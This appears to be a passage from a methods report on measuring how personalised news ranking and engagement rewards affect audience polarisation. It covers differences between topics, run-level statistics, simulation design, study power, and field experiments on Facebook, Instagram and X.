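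A "centre" label may also have attracted people who took it to mean unbiased. That would help explain why centrist articles did so well on the shared list, and it would have left them more room to decline once the lists separated. The pilot studies found similar behaviour with other labels, so the results for clicks and highlights on shuffled lists probably do not depend on the labels chosen. However, the pilots did not test how much the labels affect the gap between the two updating conditions. Both conditions used the same labels, so the labels cannot have created that gap by themselves, but they could have made it larger or smaller.

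## Allowing for differences between topics

The relative effects of personalised ranking and engagement rewards can depend on the news topic. In the simulations of D'Ignazi and colleagues, personalisation alone produced more audience extremism than the reward alone on immigration and climate change, but about the same amount on gender policies and vaccination. Simulating only vaccination would therefore have missed the difference found on immigration.

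In political science, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) argue in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* that survey experiments on a single issue hide systematic differences from issue to issue in how politicians' messages affect public opinion.

Recommendations also differ by topic on working platforms. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated accounts on each of four topics for 15 days. Each account first watched and liked 25 videos on its topic, then did the same with any video on that topic or on cooking that TikTok recommended. The feeds then showed 5,117 videos on US politics, 735 on the flat-earth theory, 126 on vaccines and 6 on climate change. Because the accounts combined watching, liking and bookmarking, the audit cannot separate the effects of personalisation from those of engagement rewards.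 But it does show that results from one topic may not hold for another, since the feeds kept showing videos on politics but showed almost none on climate change.

### Results for the four topics

The table sets the simulations of D'Ignazi and colleagues beside their live experiment.

| Topic | Simulated level with neither feature | Simulated response | Measured extremism with both features | Measured polarisation with both features |
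|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | High | Weaker response to the reward | Rose significantly | Rose |
| Climate change | High | Weaker response to the reward | Rose, but not significantly | Rose, one of the two largest increases |
| Gender policies | Lower | Strong response to both features | Rose significantly | Did not rise |
| Vaccination | Lower | Strongest response of the four | Largest rise | Rose, one of the two largest increases |

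Climate change shows that a topic can respond on one measure and hardly at all on the other. Personalisation tends to raise polarisation more than extremism, so a topic that responds weakly to the reward can still polarise strongly when both features are on. This explanation fits the results, but each topic had only three live trajectories per condition. The lack of a significant result for climate change also does not prove that it responded less than the other topics, which would require a direct test of the difference.

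### Where the differences come from

D'Ignazi and colleagues simulated each topic with its own estimates of users' stances, position bias, click preferences and highlight rates. Without a reward, highlights have no effect, so the differences between topics come from the other three inputs. Adding a reward has a larger effect on topics where users concentrate their highlights on extreme articles.

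The published results do not show which input makes vaccination so sensitive. A researcher could find out by swapping inputs between topics one at a time. If the vaccination simulation became much less sensitive when it used the highlight table from immigration, highlighting would be the main reason. Some of the apparent differences between topics will be noise, because each topic's highlight table is based on an average of about 17 clicks per entry.

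Users behaved differently on gender policies than on other topics. Extreme users chose extreme articles less often, and right-leaning users highlighted less overall. With fewer highlights from the right, the right group's list should depend more on chance when the reward is on. If strongly right-leaning users are also no more active than moderate ones, the reward should do little to promote extreme-right articles.

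These click and highlight rates don't explain why polarisation did not rise on gender policies, because the simulation used the same rates and still predicted a strong response. The discrepancy must have another source, such as chance in the few live trajectories, errors in the estimated rates, or people behaving differently on a list that updates.

A topic can also look insensitive to ranking if readers already click mostly on articles from their own side. Suppose a new ranking makes those articles 1.5 times as likely to attract a click, relative to the rest. Readers who chose their own side 50% of the time will now choose it 60% of the time, while readers who already chose it 90% of the time will rise only to 93%. The ranking influenced both groups equally, but the second group had fewer clicks on other articles that could shift. Comparing odds avoids this distortion, since the odds of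 choosing their own side rise by half for both groups.

The reward also reaches a limit when ranking by clicks already puts extreme articles at the top of a list, because rewarding highlights cannot move them any higher. This may partly explain why the reward had less effect for immigration and climate change. Studies should therefore report each topic's starting level and starting order along with the change.

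### General politics and views on a topic

D'Ignazi and colleagues asked participants for their stance on each topic and, after the last task, for their politics in general. The two sets of answers broadly matched, but many people with moderate politics overall took extreme positions on particular topics, and those who placed themselves in the centre held almost every possible stance.

The experiment grouped users by their stance on each topic, so the same person could be in the left group for vaccination and the right group for immigration. Grouping users by their general politics would have understated polarisation. Suppose users on the right of a topic click articles with an average stance of 0.5 and users on the left click articles with an average of −0.5, so audience polarisation is 1.0. If 20% of each group formed by general politics belongs on the other side of the topic, the averages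 become 0.3 and −0.3, and measured polarisation falls to 0.6 even though users' clicks have not changed.

The same error would affect estimates of highlighting. A user who is moderate overall but has strong views on immigration may highlight many articles about it. Counting those highlights as moderate behaviour makes extreme and moderate users look more alike, so a simulation based on the estimates would understate the effect of the reward.

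Readers' general politics still matters for predicting what a platform would do. If a platform built one political profile per person, the people it grouped together would disagree more on any given topic, and its personalisation would probably separate readers less than in the experiment. To estimate how much less, a study needs to measure both general politics and views on each topic. It is best to record general politics before the tasks, because reading several political articles could influence the answer. Prolific already held this information for the participants in the experiment.

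### Hard and soft news

All four topics were controversial, and there are reasons to expect an engagement reward to polarise less on other subjects. The usual evidence comes from *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), which studied 10.1 million American users over six months in 2014 and 2015. The researchers used software to divide 7 million links into "hard" content, such as politics and world affairs, and "soft" content, such as sport, entertainment and travel, and about 13% were hard. They gave each widely shared hard link an alignment score, the average political affiliation of the people who shared it. A summary for Facebook's research site, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), reports that a typical hard link was shared mostly by liberals or mostly by conservatives, and rarely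 by both equally.

Scores for hard content have two peaks, which scores for soft content lack. Germano and colleagues take this as a sign that people with extreme views are especially eager to share political news but not entertainment. In their model, an engagement reward reduces polarisation when everyone is equally willing to highlight content. They therefore see no need for an engagement tax on soft content and suggest that a tax could apply only to categories such as politics and health.

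If 50 very liberal and 50 very conservative users share a football story and no moderates do, its alignment score is zero, the same as for a story that only moderates share. A single peak in the middle of the scores therefore shows that neither side dominates the sharing of soft content, but people with extreme views could still share it more than others do.

Newer evidence suggests that the most partisan users may well be more active on both political and non-political content. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024) compared reactions per view across five political groups of American users from 2017 to 2020. On 1,231 popular news sites, the most liberal and most conservative groups gave more likes, comments and angry reactions than the centre. The pattern was very similar on some 269,000 other sites, which include entertainment and shopping but also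 any site without a rating for politics and quality, so some may be political. *Forecasting Political News Engagement on Social Media* (2026) also links activity to partisanship, though only for news, where users who engaged with less hyperpartisan news engaged less overall.

If extreme users are more active on every topic, the effect of an engagement reward depends on whether they highlight different items from other users. Someone with strong political views may like twice as many recipes as a moderate does, but if both prefer the same recipes, the reward will hardly change their order. On immigration, however, the extra likes go to one-sided articles. Germano and colleagues may therefore be right that rewards do little political harm on soft content, even if their explanation is wrong.

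A four-condition study would benefit from including a less contested topic. Personalisation should still increase polarisation there, as long as readers prefer outlets from their own side, but the engagement reward should have little effect or even reduce polarisation. The articles would still need political stances for the audience measures to work, so coverage of a space mission by left-wing and right-wing outlets would work better than recipes.

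The kind of highlight matters too. Fraxanet and colleagues found the smallest difference between extreme and centrist users for shares, and larger ones for likes, comments and angry reactions. A reward for shares might therefore favour extreme users less than a reward for likes. D'Ignazi and colleagues count shares and likes as the same, so their results cannot show whether it does.

### Comparing conditions within each topic

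Topics start at different levels of polarisation, so researchers should calculate a feature's effect separately for each topic and then average the effects. The table gives invented values of audience polarisation without an engagement reward.

| Invented data | Shared ranking | Separate rankings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Climate change | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Gender policies | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
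| Vaccination | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The average change is 0.3. Suppose the condition with separate rankings has three times as many runs on gender policies and vaccination as on the other topics, while the shared condition has equal numbers. Pooling all the runs then gives averages of 0.95 for the shared ranking and 1.1 for separate rankings. The apparent effect is 0.15, half the correct figure, because a larger share of the runs with separate rankings are on topics that start low.

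Averaging within topics gives each topic equal weight, which suits a question about the typical topic. A platform that wants to know the effect on its own readers should weight each topic by how much they read about it.

### Several events and article sets per topic

D'Ignazi and colleagues represented each topic by ten articles about one event, taken from Ground News, a site that groups different outlets' coverage of the same event. Using one event keeps the subject constant within a list, so readers choose between treatments of the same story. But it makes the effect of the topic impossible to distinguish from that of the event. Vaccination, for example, may have been the most sensitive topic because of the subject itself, or because the chosen event had an unusually attractive headline on one side.

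The agreement between the simulation and the live experiment on vaccination does not settle this, since both seem to have used the same articles. Repeating a run with those articles does not help either, because an unusually attractive headline will do well every time.

The political labels add to the uncertainty because D'Ignazi and colleagues gave each article the stance of its outlet. *A political cartography of news sharing* (2025) describes American research that found much more political segregation between individual stories than between outlets. Even when an outlet's audience was balanced overall, often only one side shared a given article. With two articles per stance, a "centre" article that appeals mainly to the left can distort half of that category.

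An experiment can cover more events without running more trajectories. The live experiment ran three trajectories per topic in each condition, all with the same articles. It could instead have used three events per topic, with one trajectory per event in each condition. Both conditions should use the same events, so that they can be compared within each event as well as within each topic.

### Why more participants cannot replace more topics

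Adding participants can make a study's claims about its own four topics as precise as needed. It can't remove all the uncertainty from a claim about political news in general, because the four topics are then a sample and another four might have given a different average. Clifford and Rainey's *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs* describes ways to analyse experiments that run many topics in parallel, an approach known as topic sampling.

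Suppose the four changes in the invented data are exactly right. Their standard deviation is 0.14, which is a measure of how much topics differ. A real study would also have chance variation between runs. If topics are a random sample, and each gets the same number of runs, then:

> standard error of the average change = √[(variance between topics + chance variance of one topic's change) ÷ number of topics]

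In the simulations of D'Ignazi and colleagues, polarisation varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Using that figure, and 250 clicks per run, a comparison of two conditions gives these results:

| Topics | Runs per topic in each condition | Total clicks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8,000 | 0.079 |
| 4 | 16 | 32,000 | 0.073 |
| 16 | 1 | 8,000 | 0.050 |
| 16 | 4 | 32,000 | 0.040 |

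Quadrupling the clicks on four topics barely improves the precision of the estimate. Spreading the original 8,000 clicks over 16 topics improves it much more and needs no extra participants. With four topics, the standard error cannot fall below 0.071 however many people take part. Four values also give a poor estimate of how much results vary between topics, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.2 standard errors each way. Even with unlimited participants, the interval around the average of 0.3 would run from 0.07 to 0.53.

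These calculations assume a random sample of topics. D'Ignazi and colleagues chose controversial ones, which is sensible for finding out whether an effect exists but may exaggerate its typical size. A researcher could instead list all the events of the past year that outlets of every stance covered, and draw topics at random from that list. The results would then apply to events of that kind, but not to stories that only one side reports.

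One run per condition is enough to estimate the average over 16 topics, but not to tell whether a particular topic is more sensitive than others or its result was due to chance. Two runs per condition would allow a rough check and lower the standard error to 0.043. That would take 16,000 clicks, or 4,000 participants doing four tasks each. Paying each participant £1.50, as in the live experiment, would cost about £6,000 before fees.

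## Repeating runs and testing small differences

Two runs of a feed can end differently even when the topic, the articles and the ranking rule are the same. The first users click on a randomly ordered list, and their clicks help determine which articles later users see at the top. An article that gets more clicks early on by chance may keep its lead. Social scientists call this path dependence. A single run with personalised ranking can therefore differ from a single run without it even if personalisation has no effect.

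### Parallel worlds

The best-known demonstration is an online music market. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) had 14,341 participants across two experiments choose among 48 songs by unknown bands. In each experiment, about 1,400 people could not see other people's choices. The rest went at random into one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they could see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with zero downloads.

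A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the group that saw no download counts. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The gap between worlds was larger in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads instead of placing them at random in a grid. Ordering songs by downloads is the change that most resembles a ranked feed, but the second experiment also had a different mix of participants (74% female, up from 36%).

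The starting order matters too. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a later experiment with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' true popularity and showed people the false figures. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

Political opinions can follow the same pattern. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, asked Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as banning cryptocurrencies. In eight of ten worlds, participants saw which party had so far been more likely to agree. Each world had about 230 people, close to the size of a run in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more favourable in some worlds and Republicans in others.

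The first ten people to answer had a lasting influence. Their party split on an issue correlated at 0.67 with the split among everyone who followed. In a second version, participants had to think about why a party might hold a view before giving their own. That correlation then fell to 0.42, and opinions in the worlds without influence became the better predictor (0.69). Chance therefore matters most where people have weak views of their own.

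Parallel worlds may also converge if they run for long enough. Macy and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Arnout van de Rijt, which found that the music worlds were moving towards the result reached without influence. Macy and colleagues saw no such movement in their own data. They had designed their display to prevent it by showing only which party was ahead, so a few people going against their party did not change what the next person saw.

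In the feed of D'Ignazi and colleagues, chance should have less influence than in these experiments, because users have firm preferences and moving up one place multiplies an article's attention by only 1.09. On a shared list ranked only by clicks, an article that gets one place ahead by luck can stay there in the long run only if the article below it is less than 9% more attractive. If the difference is larger, the more attractive article should eventually rank higher. Which of the two extreme-right articles ranks higher does not affect audience polarisation, because both have the same stance.

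### Counting runs instead of clicks

Some difference between runs remains. In the simulations of D'Ignazi and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.1. The uncertainty in an average over several runs is:

> standard error = standard deviation between runs ÷ √(number of runs)

The standard error of the average is about 0.003 for 1,000 simulated runs and about 0.06 for the three live runs per topic and condition. The difference between two of these three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.08.

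Three runs with 200 measured clicks each give three independent data points, not 600, because the clicks within a run are not independent of each other. If an extreme article lands near the top by chance early in a run, it attracts extra clicks from many later users, and those clicks all reflect the same accident. Another 200 clicks on that list would give a more precise estimate of its tilt but no information about how a new run would turn out.

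Law (2023), in *Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments Using Three Simple Statistical Formulas*, simulated a busy queue whose true average waiting time was known, and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each run as if the customers' waits were independent. Only 36 of 500 intervals (7.2%) contained the true value. This is an extreme case, because each customer's wait depends heavily on the wait of the customer before. For a feed, as for the queue, the remedy is to calculate one number per run and treat those numbers as the data, because separate runs are independent of one another.

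This makes live experiments expensive. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, explain that they needed thousands of participants because each unit of analysis was a group of several hundred people.

### Click-level tests and blocks

D'Ignazi and colleagues tested their live results with one-sided Mann–Whitney tests on individual clicks. A Mann–Whitney test ranks all the values from two conditions together and checks whether those from one condition tend to be higher. Its p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the condition had no effect. This p-value is correct only if the values are independent. After the first version of the paper, the team added tests that group clicks into blocks, including blocks of 10 to 50.

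Neighbouring users see nearly the same list, so averaging their clicks in blocks stops a brief disturbance from being counted many times. But blocks from the same run are still not independent, because they share its starting order and early history.

Suppose audience extremism has a standard deviation of 0.79 from click to click and 0.1 from run to run. If each run sampled 200 independent clicks, sampling would produce a standard deviation between runs of only 0.056 (0.79 ÷ √200). The remaining variation, about 0.083 (√(0.1² − 0.056²)), comes from lasting differences between runs. The table shows the results of comparing the averages of three runs with those of three others when the feed's features have no effect.

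| Unit of analysis | Units per condition | Standard error the test assumes | False alarms in a one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single clicks | 600 | 0.046 | About 18% |
| Blocks of 10 | 60 | 0.047 | About 17% |
| Blocks of 50 | 12 | 0.054 | About 14% |
| Whole runs | 3 | 0.082 | 5% |

On these assumptions, blocks of 10 to 50 solve only a small part of the problem. A block of 200 solves it, but because that is the whole measurement window, it leaves only three values per condition. With the same numbers, a click-level p-value of 0.001 would become about 0.04 at run level, before adjusting for the small number of runs, and results that were borderline at click level would no longer be significant.

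Audience polarisation raises a further difficulty because it is a difference between two group averages, so a single click has no polarisation value. Each click can instead be scored by how far its stance lies towards the user's own side, with the sign reversed for left-leaning users, but the average score then depends on how many clicks each group contributes. If left-leaning users average 0.9 towards their own side and right-leaning users average 0.3, audience polarisation is 1.2 whatever the size of the groups. The average score, however, is 0.66 if 60% of the clicks come from left-leaning users and 0.54 if 40% do. Two conditions could therefore differ in a click-level test without differing in polarisation.

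Blocks allow polarisation to be calculated properly, provided each block contains clicks from both sides. A block of 10 may have only about four from each side, which gives a very noisy value. Calculating polarisation once per run is simpler.

Participants also recur across topics, because each of the 1,534 people did all four tasks. Two runs on different topics share about 42 participants on average (253 ÷ 6). Someone who prefers extreme articles on immigration may prefer them on vaccination too, so a test that pooled clicks over topics would count that person's taste up to four times. The software chose a ranking separately for each task, which spreads such people over both conditions, so the effect on a comparison of runs should be small. The problem would be serious if the same 250 people went through all four topics together in one condition, and the researcher should then count their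 four runs as a single cluster.

### Exact tests on whole runs

An exact test suits a small number of runs because it makes no assumption about how their values are distributed. It considers every way of assigning the condition labels to the runs. With three runs in each condition, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six values belong to the feed with both features, and all 20 are equally likely if the features have no effect.

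The strongest possible result is that the three runs with both features have the three highest values. This would happen by chance once in 20 times, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05 for a one-sided test and 0.10 for a two-sided test. Therefore, no analysis of whole runs from a single topic can meet the usual standard of p < 0.05, however large the effect.

A stratified test solves this by combining the four topics. The researcher rearranges the labels only within each topic, so differences in the topics' starting levels do not affect the result. This gives 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 possible arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.000006.

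The test can also give a small p-value when one topic shows the opposite effect. Each topic has nine pairs, each with one run from each condition. Suppose the run with both features is more polarised in all nine pairs on immigration, climate change and vaccination, but in only three of the nine on gender policies. The total is then 30 of 36 pairs. Of the 160,000 arrangements, 790 give a total of 30 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.005.

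These figures are invented. The test needs only one value per run, so D'Ignazi and colleagues could apply it to their existing 24 runs. It would support a claim about the average effect over the four topics, but a claim about vaccination alone would still need more runs on that topic.

### Burn-in and the measurement window

The value for each run depends on which clicks go into it. The first clicks mostly reflect the random starting order, so researchers often discard them as a burn-in period. Discarding too few lets the starting order bias the result, but discarding too many makes the result noisier because few clicks remain. Measuring extremism on 100 clicks instead of 200 raises the sampling error from 0.056 to 0.079.

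Law recommends Welch's graphical method, in which the researcher makes many pilot runs, averages the outcome across runs at each point in time, and looks for where the curve flattens. D'Ignazi and colleagues similarly arrived at a burn-in of about 50 clicks by using simulations to estimate how long a ranking takes to settle.

In a four-condition study, each condition should have its own curve, because clicks accumulate more slowly in separate lists than in a shared one. All four conditions should then use the longest burn-in. Otherwise, they would differ in how settled they were as well as in their features.

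Discarding the start of a run, or burn-in, is not always right. Law distinguishes systems that run indefinitely from those with a natural end, such as an office that closes each evening. A list of articles about one event has a natural end because people lose interest in the event. Early readers see a partly random list, and their clicks are part of what the feed does. The outcome should include all the clicks if the question is about everything people read on the event, but exclude the burn-in if the question is about what the ranking rule does once it has settled. A study can report both if it names one as primary in advance.

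### Reusing random numbers in simulations

Simulations allow a kind of comparison that is impossible with people. The same 250 synthetic users can arrive in the same order, with the same luck, under all four conditions. The usual name for this method is common random numbers. It reduces noise because a run with an unusually extreme audience will tend to be extreme in every condition, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of what they share. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the formula:

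> variance of the average difference = (variance with the feature + variance without it − 2 × covariance) ÷ number of pairs

If both standard deviations are 0.1 and the paired results have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of their difference is a fifth of what it would be with unrelated runs, so the simulation needs only a fifth as many runs for the same precision. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports savings of more than tenfold in some health models. The savings may be smaller for a simulated feed, because the lists diverge and later users face different choices.

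Programmers usually try to match runs by starting the random-number generator from the same seed, so that it produces the same sequence each time. Buffalo and colleagues explain why this often fails. Suppose a program draws a random number for a user's highlight only when η is above zero. At η = 0, it draws two numbers per user, one for stance and one for the click. At η = 100, it draws three. The third number in the sequence then decides the second user's stance at η = 0 but the first user's highlight at η = 100, and from that point on the two runs no longer have the same users.

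The solution is to tie each random number to an event instead of a place in the sequence. The program calculates the number from the seed, the user's ID and the decision, such as "run 17, user 42, highlight". The user then gets the same random number for that decision in every condition, whatever else the program has drawn.

Clicks need one more precaution, which is to keep the articles in a fixed order when matching them to random numbers. A program often picks an article by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into ten segments, one for each article, and seeing where the random number falls. If the segments follow the order of the list, a number near zero always selects the top article, even when the two conditions rank different articles first. With a fixed order, the same number will usually select the same article in both conditions unless its chance of a click has changed.

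Buffalo and colleagues describe checking whether runs are properly matched by adding a placebo, a change that draws extra random numbers but has no effect on anyone. If the results differ from those of the original program, the runs are not properly matched. This does not make the average results wrong, because each condition is still a valid simulation, but the pairing removes less noise than it should.

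Because the runs are matched in sets of four, the researcher has to calculate the two main effects and the interaction within each set, then find the average and standard error of each over the sets. In a live experiment, the most the researcher can do to match runs is use the same set of random starting orders in every condition.

### Why p-values say little about simulations

With enough simulated runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the true difference in polarisation is 0.01, an unpaired comparison of 1,000 runs per condition will typically give a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. With 10,000 runs per condition, the p-value will typically be less than one in a billion. On a scale from −4 to 4, a difference of 0.01 is trivial in both cases.

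White, Rassweiler and colleagues, in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, describe a model of a rocky reef whose developers ran 24,000 simulations to compare three assumptions about how lobsters hunt sea urchins. The p-value was below 10⁻¹⁵, but the developers looked at the results and concluded that the choice of assumption had little effect. White and colleagues also object to testing whether the conditions differ, because the programmer gave them different rules and so already knows that they do. Researchers should instead measure how large the difference is, and decide in advance what size would matter.

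The second objection is weaker for an interaction, which could be almost exactly zero even if both features have an effect. It also does not apply to the earlier check of the program, in which all simulated users have the same click and highlight rates and the true average polarisation should be zero. For the main results, the effect with its standard error is more informative than a p-value, though the standard error does not include the uncertainty in the measured click and highlight rates.

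### Planning a live four-condition study

With people, each run costs money, so it is worth calculating how many a study needs. The calculation requires the standard deviation between runs, σ, and the smallest effect, δ, that the study should be able to detect. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is δ, the formulas are:

> runs per condition for a main effect = 7.85 × σ² ÷ δ²
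>
> runs per condition for one feature's effect at one setting of the other = 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²
>
> runs per condition for the interaction = 31.4 × σ² ÷ δ²

7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. A main effect needs the fewest runs because it averages two differences, using data from all four conditions. The interaction subtracts one difference from the other, so its standard error is twice as large as for a main effect and it needs four times as many runs.

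Suppose a study has four runs per topic in each condition, or 16 per condition over the four topics. That makes 64 runs of 250 clicks, or 16,000 clicks. If each participant does four tasks, the study needs 4,000 participants. It could detect these effects on polarisation, averaged over its own four topics:

| Effect | Detectable if σ = 0.1 | Detectable if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of either feature | 0.07 | 0.14 |
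| Effect of one feature with the other on (or off) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Interaction | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The first column uses the variation in D'Ignazi and colleagues' simulations. The second is probably more realistic for polarisation in live runs. A window of 200 clicks might include 80 from each political side. If stances within each side have a standard deviation of 1.25, sampling alone gives polarisation a standard deviation of about 0.2 (1.25 × √(1/80 + 1/80)). The lower figure from the simulations may reflect a longer window. A standard deviation of 0.1 is plausible for extremism, which is averaged over all 200 clicks.

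Data from the existing live experiment could be used to decide between the figures. Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, but pooling the variation within all eight combinations of topic and condition would narrow the uncertainty to roughly −25% to +50%.

In the earlier round-number example, personalisation had a main effect on polarisation of 0.43, the reward had one of 0.16, and the interaction was 0.10. If the true effects were similar, a study with 16 runs per condition would easily detect the effect of personalisation. It would have a good chance of detecting the effect of the reward even if σ were 0.2, but it would probably miss the interaction. Detecting the interaction would take 32 runs per condition and 8,000 participants if σ were 0.1, or more than 31,000 participants if σ were 0.2.

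Splitting a fixed number of clicks into more runs usually reduces the standard error, as long as each run has time to settle. With the variation assumed earlier for extremism and a burn-in of 50 clicks per run, 1,000 clicks give a standard error of 0.05 when split into four runs, 0.064 with two and 0.087 with one. Longer runs become more attractive if most of the noise comes from sampling clicks, or if the differences between runs fade with time.

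### One-sided tests and several outcomes

A one-sided test looks for an effect in only one direction. D'Ignazi and colleagues used one because they expected both features together to raise extremism and polarisation. A one-sided test for an increase needs about 21% fewer runs than a two-sided test at the same 5% level, but it cannot detect a significant fall. This makes it a poor choice for the engagement reward, which the theory of Germano and colleagues predicts will reduce polarisation when extreme and moderate users are equally willing to highlight. The direction of the interaction is even harder to predict. A four-condition study should therefore use two-sided tests unless its plan gives a strong reason not to.

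A study with several primary results also has to correct for the greater chance of a false alarm. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. If the two main effects and the interaction are all primary results, each would have to reach p < 0.0167, and the study would need 22 runs per condition instead of 16.

Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. The smallest of the three p-values must be below 0.0167, the next below 0.025 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. A study with one primary comparison needs no correction for that comparison, which is another reason to choose one in advance.

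### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result does not show that a feature has no effect, because the study may have been too small. To support a claim that the reward hardly matters, or that the two features do not reinforce each other, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The test starts from the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest effect that would change anyone's decision.

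Translating polarisation into clicks makes it easier to choose the smallest difference that matters. If one in 20 readers on each side switches from a centrist article to a moderate one from their own side, audience polarisation rises by 0.10. A regulator might reasonably decide that a smaller rise does not justify a new rule. Researchers should record this limit in their plan before the data come in, because a limit chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to include the result.

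The usual equivalence test combines two one-sided tests, one to show that the effect is above −0.10 and one to show that it is below 0.10. Both succeed at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between those limits.

Suppose the study with 16 runs per condition estimates the interaction at 0.04, with a standard error of 0.05. The 90% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.12. The estimate is not significantly different from zero, but the interaction could still be larger than 0.10, so the researcher cannot rule out one large enough to matter. With 40 runs per condition and the same estimate, the interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.09, and the researcher could conclude that any interaction is too small to matter.

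If the true interaction is zero and σ is 0.1, a study needs about 35 runs per condition for an 80% chance of showing that the interaction lies within these limits. Showing the same for a main effect takes nine. The planned study could therefore show that a feature has a negligible average effect on polarisation, but it would need to be more than twice as large to show that the interaction is negligible. If σ is 0.2, the required number of runs quadruples, to about 35 per condition even for the main effects.

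## Reading field evidence in which both features changed at once

The best-known field studies of news feeds followed real users over weeks or months, but they changed personalised ranking and engagement rewards together, so they did not compare the four conditions. Some replaced a platform's whole algorithm with a chronological or random feed. Others compared people before and after an update that changed several parts of the ranking.

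Studies that replace the algorithm with a chronological or random feed also remove ranking by popularity. In the four-condition design, the feed with neither feature still ranks articles by clicks, so a chronological or random feed is a fifth condition.

| Feed | Ranks by popularity | Rewards highlights | Differs between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared list, clicks only | Yes | No | No |
| Typical platform algorithm | Yes | Yes | Yes, through ranking and followed accounts |
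| Chronological | No | No | Yes, through followed accounts |
| Random | No | No | Only by chance |

The measured effect of an algorithm depends on what replaces it. In the earlier invented data, audience polarisation was 1.0 with neither feature (a shared popularity list) and 2.0 with both. Suppose a chronological feed also scores 2.0, because people mostly follow like-minded accounts. An experiment that moves users from the algorithm to the chronological feed would then show no effect, even though polarisation is 1.0 higher with both features than with the shared list. If the chronological feed scored 1.5, the same experiment would show a fall of 0.5.

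### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram, run in cooperation with Meta during the 2020 US election campaign. For three months, consenting users either kept the usual algorithm or saw the newest posts first.

The switch removed Meta's predictions of what each user would engage with, along with the weights on those predictions. It ordered posts by recency instead, which favours accounts that post often. The feeds remained personal because people still saw posts from accounts they had chosen.

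Guess and colleagues found that people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and were less active. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Summarising the Facebook results, Germano and colleagues add that Facebook's algorithm had shown people more like-minded sources and fewer moderate or mixed ones. Switching to a chronological feed had no detectable effect on political attitudes or affective polarisation.

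Several of these changes could have offset one another. Seeing more moderate sources might reduce polarisation, seeing more politics might increase it, and spending less time on the platform should weaken any effect. The experiment measured only their combined effect, so its null result does not show that personalisation and engagement rewards each have no effect. The introduction to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, goes further than this evidence allows when it cites this experiment and two parallel ones, on reshares and like-minded sources, to suggest that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation.

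Critics have also questioned which algorithm the experiment tested. Around the election, Meta made emergency changes to its ranking to limit misinformation. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that people who kept the algorithm had therefore seen an unusual version of it for part of the study.

Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for the feeds people saw, but the result may not apply to normal times. Chronological feeds contained more untrustworthy content than feeds ranked under the emergency changes. That difference could shrink or reverse if Meta's usual ranking shows more such content than the emergency version did. The emergency changes also make it harder to separate the causes of the result, because demoting misinformation is neither personalisation nor an engagement reward.

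### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The 2020 experiment tested only the effect of switching an algorithm off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the effect of switching one on. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid X users in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, for about seven weeks. They ran the experiment without X's cooperation.

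The 4,965 people who completed the final survey fall into two experiments, according to the feed they used before the study. About half of the 1,206 who had used the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and about half of the 3,759 who had used the algorithm switched it off. The table compares each group of switchers with similar users who kept their original setting.

| Effect, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
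|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policies and current events | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of followed accounts that are conservative | +0.17* | +0.01 |

An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level. For example, 25% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

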